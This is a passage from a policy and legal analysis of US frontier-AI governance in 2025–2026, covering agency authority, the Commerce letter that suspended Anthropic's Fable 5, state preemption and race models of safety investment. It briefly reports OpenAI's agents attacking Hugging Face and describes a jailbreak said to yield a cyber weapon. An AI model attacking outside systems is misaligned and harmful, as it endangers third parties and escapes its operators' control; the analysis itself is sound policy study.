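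They are less convincing about the burden of reporting. They say the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required an email every few months from each of about five companies. But the department also planned to send follow-up questions, which companies would have had to answer within 30 days. John Villasenor, writing for Brookings, worried that the government would be compiling a list of targets for foreign spies, because the reports would show which companies had the most valuable models and how they protected them. Reporting may still be worth requiring, but officials would have to guard the companies' answers very carefully.

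Winter and Bullock also overstate the case for spending. They argue that even if a measure had only a 5% chance of helping, the benefits would justify its cost a thousand times over. The same reasoning would justify almost any programme with a small chance of success, including programmes that compete for the same few experts.

The hardest part of this strategy is deciding when to stop preparing and start regulating. People who disagree about the risks today will probably also disagree about whether new evidence is clear enough. Winter and Bullock suggest conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. A law could, for example, require a company to get approval before releasing a model if a particular test shows that the model can help with biological weapons. Legislators would have to agree on the test now, but they could debate it before a particular company's product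 was at stake.

### What businesses need from a changing rule

A government that stays free to change its rules can leave companies unsure what to build. Suppose Pinecrest is considering a $100 million data centre. It would earn $160 million if the rules stay as they are and only $20 million if they become much stricter. Pinecrest thinks there is a 70% chance the rules will stay the same. Building now has an expected return of $118 million, for an expected profit of $18 million.

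But Pinecrest could wait a year to see what the government does and build only if the rules stay the same. If the delay costs it $10 million in lost sales, it would have a 70% chance of making $50 million, or $35 million on average. Waiting is better, even though building now would probably be profitable. If enough companies make this calculation, uncertainty about regulation delays investment before any new rule exists.

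This matters less for the largest developers, which can't easily wait while their competitors build, than for a small company choosing what to sell or an auditor deciding whether to hire staff for Illinois's audits in 2028. When governments keep postponing rules, companies that prepare early can also lose out. A business that spent money preparing for the EU's high-risk duties to start in August 2026 gained little over a competitor that had assumed they would be delayed.

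Winter and Bullock can partly answer this objection. Doing nothing also creates uncertainty, because a frightened public may demand harsh rules after an accident. Bullock expects companies to prefer a regulator that could then respond in a competent and targeted way. Developers did not object to the basic idea of the reports proposed in 2024, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the reports' content and frequency.

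The order gave businesses little stability and didn't preserve the government's flexibility. Companies built reporting systems for a duty that lasted a year, and officials lost a source of information that would have been useful when models improved in 2026. A statute could have made the duty to report permanent while letting an agency adjust the threshold.

Companies could plan around such adjustments if they knew when to expect them. The agency could review the threshold every January and give six months' notice of any change, with a faster procedure for emergencies. Pinecrest would then know when the agency would decide on the 2029 threshold and how long it would have to prepare, though not what the number would be.

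## Legal authority and limits on discretion

Pinecrest, the fictional developer, could plan around a yearly review of the threshold only if the agency had the legal power to set one. If the agency lacked that power, a court might strike down the rule after Pinecrest had spent money complying with it. Pinecrest might also obey an unlawful order because it couldn't wait for a court to rule.

### What officials can already do

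Even without a federal statute on frontier models, officials have some power over AI developers under older laws that apply to companies of every kind.

| Source of power | What officials can do to a developer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing law | Refuse or end government contracts | Has little effect on a company that doesn't sell to the government |
| Export Control Reform Act | Require a licence to export an item or release technology to a foreigner | There must be an export of something the act covers |
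| Federal Trade Commission Act | Act against unfair or deceptive practices | Officials must prove that the practice was unfair or deceptive |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | The president must declare an emergency, and the act protects "informational materials" |

Officials sometimes use these powers aggressively. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the Defense Department's labelling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk "legally dubious", and the company was still fighting the label in court in June.

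### How courts read an old statute

Officials who apply an old statute to a new technology may have to persuade a court that the statute covers it. Until 2024, the 1984 decision *Chevron* made this easier, because courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even when the judges would have read it differently.

The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A federal agency had required herring boat owners to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, although the fisheries statute did not clearly specify who should pay. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They can learn from the agency's view, especially on technical facts, but they don't have to adopt it.

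Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still delegate to an agency the power to define a term, fill in the details of a scheme, or decide what is "reasonable" or "appropriate". A judge then checks that the delegation is constitutional, determines its limits, and confirms that the agency gave sensible reasons for what it did within them.

Suppose a statute required the Commerce Department to define "frontier model" by training computation and dangerous capabilities. A developer could not overturn the department's definition in court by showing that a judge would have preferred a threshold of 10^27 operations to the department's 10^26. The developer might win if the department had ignored strong evidence, or had used a criterion that was not in the statute, such as the developer's revenue.

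The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle for agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency claimed that its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants let it move electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables across the country. The Supreme Court held that an agency claiming power of such economic and political importance needs clear authorisation from Congress, and that a plausible reading of vague words isn't enough. In 2023 the Court used the same doctrine to stop President Biden from cancelling about $430 billion of student debt.

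It is unclear how far the major questions doctrine applies to national security and foreign affairs, where the government has found most of its power over AI. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, and the dissenters thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs at all.

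### Could an existing law support licensing?

Suppose the Commerce Department used its power over exports to require every frontier developer to get a federal licence before releasing a model in the United States. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently whether selling a model to Americans is an export. Developers would also argue that Congress would not have implicitly granted control over an enormous industry in a law about foreign trade. The department would probably lose on both points. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicts that courts would quickly block a licensing system with no plausible statutory basis, even with a Supreme Court majority friendly to President Trump.

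Both objections would mostly disappear if Congress passed a law that required a licence for certain models and let an agency define which ones. Congress would still have to give the agency a guiding principle, but that test is fairly easy to pass, and in 2025 the Court applied it leniently to the fund that subsidises phone and internet service. Developers could also argue that a licence requirement restricted their freedom of speech, and the outcome of that challenge is harder to predict.

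The two doctrines make express delegation more valuable. They do much less to restrain an official who acts through requests, private letters or threats to sue, as three episodes from December 2025 to June 2026 show.

### An order cancelled three hours before the ceremony

On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, attribute the cancellation to David Sacks, the former White House adviser, who had called the president that morning without telling other officials. Sacks reportedly passed on industry worries that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and help China catch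 up.

The draft already contained the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead.

Trump signed a new version on 2 June without a ceremony. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported that day that it was not immediately clear how much had changed. "Nearly identical" is a fair description of the text, but it understates what the objectors won, because the shorter review period was the change companies had most reason to care about.

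Trump could drop an executive order without justifying it, and nobody could have challenged this in court. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, does not apply to the president. An agency, however, has to explain why it is abandoning a rule. In 1983, the Court set aside the Reagan administration's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because officials had not justified it properly.

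Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that the May draft order had drawbacks. A developer that took part would ship its model later than one that didn't, and a classified test for choosing which models to review could let officials favour particular companies. They still thought the order was worth having, because otherwise the government would get access to models through private arrangements that varied from case to case. They concluded that only Congress could provide stability.

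Members of Congress also take calls from lobbyists, and a committee chair can abandon a bill after a single call. But the bill's text stays public, and another member can introduce it again. Trump also faced pressure from outside industry. Days before the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters had urged him to make testing compulsory.

### The letter that took Fable offline

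Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the company released Fable 5 to the public. It imposed a licence requirement for foreign users "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The letter also covered Mythos 5, which is the same underlying system without some of Fable's safeguards (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The law firm described the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

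The public learned the reason for the directive mainly from people arguing about it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which officials had described to it only verbally. According to the company, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model.

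Sacks gave a much more serious account, which Rozenshtein summarises. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon, and that officials used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

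Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). But a person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, the Miami Herald reported. Both could be true if the jailbreak was discovered only after the tests. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the danger was as serious as Sacks described.

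### Did the statute cover it?

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The section on emerging technologies expressly lets the secretary impose an interim control by informing a single person that a licence is required. However, in the text reproduced by LegalFix, a legal website, this power applies to technology that the government has identified through a process described earlier in the section. That process involves several departments and a public comment period. Kessler testified that no other departments had reviewed the restriction and that none needed to for a letter of this kind. His answer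 fits the military-intelligence regulation better than the section on emerging technologies.

The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. A risk from Chinese or Russian spies doesn't obviously justify cutting off a Canadian accountant. Officials could reply that a Chinese agent can pose as a Canadian online, but Lutnick did not make that argument in the letter.

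It is also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question into Fable and reads the answer never receives the model's weights, design or source code. The department explained in 2016 that having potential access to a technology doesn't count as receiving it. It had also said in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and companies had relied on them since, according to Mayer Brown. The Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would give the department power over remote access, passed the House in January 2026.

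The department could have answered that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained about this. But the same essay points out that a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the export rules still don't treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

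Rozenshtein suggested a narrower theory. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a reply from Fable that helped someone build a hacking tool might be controlled. That theory would support restricting dangerous answers more easily than banning all foreign use. To justify the ban, officials would have had to show that Anthropic's filters didn't reliably catch those answers.

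The department had a respectable argument for controlling the weights or particular outputs, but a weak one for controlling every conversation with a foreigner. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, but he had not seen the letter, which Bloomberg published the next day.

### How Anthropic could have challenged the letter

A weak legal argument can prevail if nobody can get a court to examine it properly. Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's public comment requirements and its sections on judicial review, as the statute's text on govinfo shows. *Loper Bright* rests on one of those judicial review sections.

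A company can still claim that officials acted outside their powers, but this is much harder to prove than an ordinary mistake. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected such a claim from a Chinese textile company on the department's export blacklist because the company had not shown an obvious violation of the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared these claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate throw in American football that rarely works. *Out of Control*, an article about a different export rule, also judged the available court challenges unlikely to succeed.

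Constitutional claims are also possible. Anthropic, for example, might have argued that the government was punishing it for its dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies.

Under BIS's *Part 756*, a company can also appeal within the department against many kinds of export decision that directly harm it. The appeal goes to the under secretary and must be filed within 45 days. For this letter, the deadline would have been 27 July, and the appeal would have gone to Kessler, whose boss had signed the letter.

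Anthropic could have ignored the letter and contested the penalty, since the act requires a hearing before a civil fine. The base maximum is $300,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. If access by each of 10,000 foreign users counted as a separate violation, the fines could reach $3 billion. People who wilfully broke the rules could also go to prison. A sensible lawyer would have told the company to switch the models off before disputing the letter.

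### How the restriction ended

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked which tests supported the decision, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to have the restriction lifted. They requested answers by 26 June.

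In his letter of that date, which partly lifted the restriction on Mythos, Lutnick said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls on 30 June. Fable had been offline for 18 days, and customers could use it again on 1 July. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

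Legion LegalTech, the customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once it regained access. No court therefore decided whether the letter was lawful, and the department can use the same argument again.

Kessler seemed to regard this as useful. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to volunteer for testing under the June order, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't. Tim Wu would call this a regulatory threat. It also means that review under the order is voluntary only to the extent that the department refrains from using export controls to compel it.

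### Suing states without a federal AI law

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, targeted state AI laws. Trump couldn't cancel these laws himself, so he told federal agencies to discourage them indirectly. The attorney general was to sue states over them. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and make the states that had them ineligible for certain broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when state AI laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

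Attorney General Pam Bondi created a task force on 9 January 2026 whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) reported that the task force had filed no lawsuits by early March, partly because it was expected under the executive order to wait for the Commerce Department's list. In the meantime, companies had to keep obeying state laws. Farmer's *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* (2026) stresses that a state can enforce its law until a court blocks that particular law.

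The task force would have a hard time with its main arguments because preemption needs a federal law on the subject, and Congress had declined to restrict the states on AI. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the order with airline deregulation and car emissions, where Congress itself decided to restrict the states.

The government could also argue that state laws on frontier models burden interstate commerce, because a developer normally builds one model for the whole country. This challenge would probably fail, because the laws treat local and out-of-state companies alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that also treated them alike, a ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all the affected farms were in other states.

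The order's best argument may be that some disclosure requirements violate the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and other controversial content. A court might treat AI safety reports differently, since they describe how a company tests its own product. Still, a state that asks for opinions on contested subjects as well as facts should expect developers to make this argument.

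### The FTC statement and the broadband money

The FTC's statement was due by 11 March 2026. It rests on the theory that a state law against biased AI might force a developer to change truthful answers, which would make the new answers deceptive under federal law. *March 2026* reports that commentators described the theory as untested. It requires showing that the original answers were truthful and that less biased ones would mislead customers, which seems hard to establish for a whole law. For example, correcting a system that rejects qualified job applicants because of their age doesn't deceive anyone.

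A policy statement also has little legal force, however the FTC words it. In 2009 the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's announcement that its labelling rules overrode state lawsuits. After *Loper Bright*, judges have even less reason to accept an agency's opinion about which state laws its statute overrides.

Conditions on federal funding could be more effective. About $21 billion remained in the part of the broadband programme that the order targeted. But Congress created the programme, and Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call (*State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order*, 2026) that the executive has limited power to change the conditions on such grants by itself. The Supreme Court has also said that conditions on federal money must be clear in advance and related to the programme's purpose, and it isn't obvious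 how a state's AI discrimination law relates to rural broadband. A governor might still give up the law to keep the money, especially if a lawsuit to recover the money would take years.

### Colorado rewrites its law and Utah drops a bill

Trump named only one state law in the order, Colorado's AI act. The act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring, but the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026.

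Trump could reasonably count the rewriting of Colorado's act as a success, but his order probably wasn't the only cause. Local businesses had objected to the act from the beginning, and the state's legislators had postponed it before he signed the order. The new law also went through the ordinary legislative process, so it doesn't show that the order's legal theories were right.

According to Roll Call, the White House told Utah legislators in a one-page memo in February that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's bill on frontier models and considered it "unfixable", but gave no legal reasons. Fiefia later withdrew the bill. Republican legislators in Utah have political reasons to listen to a Republican president, regardless of how a court would rule on his powers.

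By June, other states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois passed the strictest of the three frontier-model laws that summer.

### Emergency powers or arbitrary ones?

*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that these episodes fit a pattern in which Trump's administration prefers discretion to rules, avoids procedures that would let courts review its decisions, and controls access to valuable things to reward friends and punish enemies. The June order, for instance, gives no criteria for choosing "trusted partners", and one law firm was soon advising companies to position themselves for selection. Representative Gregory Meeks made a similar complaint about private letters to individual companies, which he contrasted with public rules that apply to everyone.

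Defenders say the government was responding to an urgent danger with powers Congress had already granted. They argue that seeking public comment on a cyber weapon would mean describing it to attackers. The department had used the same kind of letter for chip exports, and it withdrew this one within three weeks, after Anthropic agreed to further precautions.

Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, accepts part of each account. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), he said the administration was responding to real security problems and that writing rules for frontier AI is very difficult. But he thought the letter showed that the supposedly voluntary testing regime was really mandatory. He also worried that other developers would expect the same treatment whenever someone found a flaw in their models, which could eventually discourage investment.

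The emergency argument explains why officials acted within a day, but not why they gave Anthropic so little detail or set no end date for the restriction. Officials could have shown the company the evidence in confidence and promised to review the decision after a week, without telling attackers anything. Once the immediate danger had passed, they could have replaced the letter with a public rule. Mayer Brown notes that the export regulations have a holding category for emerging items, which the department could use to set the same technical threshold for every developer.

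Congress passed the export-control act, authorised letters to individual companies, and removed most judicial review, so critics should be careful about treating the letter as lawless. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended repealing the same exemption from judicial review in an earlier export law. It thought courts could review export decisions without disrupting foreign policy if Congress designed the process carefully. Congress still included the exemption when it passed the current act in 2018.

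### Writing down the limits

A statute written specifically for AI could therefore give officials at least as much discretion as Lutnick had. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Officials may need the power to shut down an out-of-control model, but they could badly abuse that power if the statute said only that they may use it in an emergency.

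In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act would partly meet that standard by requiring evidence for a suspension and making a provisional order lapse by day 45. The Fable letter had no expiry date but lasted only 18 days, so the breadth of an official's discretion doesn't determine how severely they use it.

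Prompt court review would have made the most difference in June. A judge could have examined the jailbreak evidence in private within a few days and asked why a narrower restriction wouldn't work. Secrecy is a weak reason to prevent such review, since the department's regulations already include a procedure for protecting national security information in court. Congress could allow review for any order that takes a product away from American customers and leave ordinary export decisions as they are.

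Written limits also need someone with a reason to enforce them. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider whether to end each national emergency, but for decades they didn't. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force. If an AI statute let a suspension continue until Congress voted to end it, it might last a very long time. An order that expired unless officials could persuade a judge to renew it would be safer.

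## How competition between developers affects safety investment

An emergency order usually stops one company while its competitors carry on. When the Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's Fable model offline for 18 days in June 2026, other developers kept selling theirs. A company that chooses to slow down to test a model for longer or protect it better also risks losing customers and its technical lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

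### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

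A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between them. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose Pinecrest, the fictional developer, has a lead of d over a rival called Saltmarsh, and each knows the other's capability. If Pinecrest chooses safety s, Saltmarsh can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − d. Saltmarsh would then succeed with a probability of about s − d, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets Pinecrest win, it expects (1 − e)s. Saltmarsh therefore overtakes when

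s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

If Pinecrest leads by d, the safest it can be without losing the race is s = d/e, or complete safety if d is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for when all teams know each other's capabilities.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, Pinecrest chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. It would like to be safer, since a disaster would hurt it too. But if it raised its safety level to 0.5, Saltmarsh could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is worth more to Saltmarsh than the 0.25 it would expect from letting Pinecrest win.

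The paper does not include a government. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, a reader suggested adding a regulator. The simplest way to do that is to set a minimum safety level. The table uses the same lead and enmity, with Pinecrest assumed to win ties.

| Minimum safety level | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pinecrest | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 for both | Pinecrest | 0.5 | 50% |
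| 0.7 for both | Pinecrest | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.5 for Pinecrest only | Saltmarsh | Just under 0.3 | Just over 70% |
| 0.7 for Pinecrest only | Saltmarsh | Just under 0.5 | Just over 50% |

A minimum safety investment of 0.7 for both companies lets Pinecrest raise its investment to 0.9, because Saltmarsh can no longer threaten to win by cutting corners. Even a minimum of 0.3, which is below Pinecrest's current level, makes the race safer for the same reason.

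If the rule covers only Pinecrest, the companies keep undercutting each other on safety until Pinecrest reaches its legal minimum and Saltmarsh passes it. A weak rule of this kind is worse than no rule, while a strict one still reduces the risk slightly. But the strict rule lowers Pinecrest's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.25, so Pinecrest would lobby hard against it. If only Pinecrest had to meet a minimum of 0.7, it would need a lead of at least 0.35 to win.

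### More competitors and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, their formulas give an average risk of 73% for two teams that know each other's capabilities and 87% for five.

They also found that knowledge about capability can be harmful. If no team knew any team's capability, including its own, those risks would fall to 60% and 84%. This gives officials some reason to keep the results of capability tests confidential, as they do under the June order. The paper varies only what teams know about capability, so it gives no reason to hide what a company does about safety.

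The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that only the first team wins anything, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars from AI models that keep overtaking each other. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, and that the teams race only once, so nobody can learn from a small accident or punish a reckless rival in the next round.

The assumption of a single winner would be more realistic if AI systems could improve themselves without human help, since a small lead might then grow very quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it builds such systems. He may be overstating what the lawyers wrote. But if companies believe that the winner takes everything, they will behave as the model predicts even if they are mistaken.

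### When a safety rule costs more than it saves

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a race between developers needs regulation. In its models, unsafe developers move faster than safe ones but may lose everything in a setback. Developers gradually copy whichever approach has been more successful.

Suppose cutting corners on safety makes development 1.5 times as fast but carries a chance p of a setback, and the prize is far larger than any other income. Two unsafe developers then earn, on average, 1.5(1 − p) times as much per month as two safe ones, so the pair is better off being safe when p is above about 33%.

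However, an unsafe developer that faces a safe one takes the whole prize instead of sharing it. Averaged over both kinds of opponent, an unsafe developer earns 4.5(1 − p) times as much as a safe one. Safe behaviour therefore spreads by itself only when p is above about 78%.

At risk levels between 33% and 78%, competition pushes developers into risks that leave them all worse off, and a safety rule would help them. Below 33%, the same rule would only delay a prize that was worth the risk to them. Han and colleagues concluded that regulators need to know how soon someone could win as well as how risky the work is, and that encouraging risk-taking can even make sense in a slow race. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a later overview, likewise separates the conditions in which risky behaviour emerges from those in which developers collectively prefer it.

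Permitting a 33% chance of disaster would be absurd for frontier AI. That threshold, above which safety becomes worthwhile, counts only the developer's losses from a setback. If each setback also harmed the public by ten times the developer's loss, the threshold would fall to about 3%. The result is still a fair reason for caution about regulating small risks. The developer of a harmless translation tool, for example, gains little from rules written for a model that can design viruses.

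### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's changing safety policy fits the race model quite well. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. From October 2024, the policy let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without similar protections, though people often describe the pledge as unconditional. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge.

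Anthropic cited "a collective action problem" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

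Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix lists two situations in which Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model, defined for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

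Anthropic does not promise to delay in the most dangerous situation, when a careless competitor is close behind. In the race model's terms, it promises high safety when its lead, d, is large or when every developer accepts the same minimum. Anthropic is honest about its incentives here, and this limited promise is arguably more useful to legislators than a pledge the company would have broken under pressure. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

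Anthropic's policy makes it harder for the company to use competitors as a general excuse. If Anthropic decides to proceed largely because other companies' models already create similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision. The company must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still included the appendix on competitors.

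Other developers have written similar clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before adjusting them, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 noted that its measures would protect society only if other organisations adopted similar ones.

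Clauses like these could lead to a gradual decline in safety. One company relaxes a safeguard because a competitor has, and a third then cites both to justify doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, in which each team lowers its safety slightly in response to the last reduction. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor would slow the decline but not stop it.

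### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed down in 2026, usually for weeks. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI announced in August that the training pause would last two weeks.

Anthropic also accepted delays. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment.

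Outsiders can't easily verify a postponement. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, and Tech Trenches accepts that it probably did postpone something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

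Anthropic delayed frontier training by more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights, according to the prospectus cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A thief who copied the weights would wipe out much of Anthropic's lead, so the company had a commercial reason to wait as well as a public-spirited one. A longer test for biological risks would be better evidence that the company is willing to sacrifice speed, because it protects the public much more than it protects Anthropic's lead.

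Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research is exempt. Amodei said the waiting period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait for each new model hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level of capability once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total 84 days, but they would delay progress by less than that because researchers could keep working with the previous model. But Anthropic can accept a 14-day wait without any competitor's agreement, which is probably why it chose such a short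 one.

### The call to pace the frontier

The July attack and the growing use of AI to build its successors led Amodei to publish "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, having companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then seeking international coordination that includes China.

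More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in July asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI research, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's essay the same day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities in this way would leave the race largely unchanged, because a developer could still use its best model internally to build the next one.

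In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments and independent testing, put evaluators inside companies, limit AI self-improvement and tie further progress to safety. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the limit on self-improvement might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

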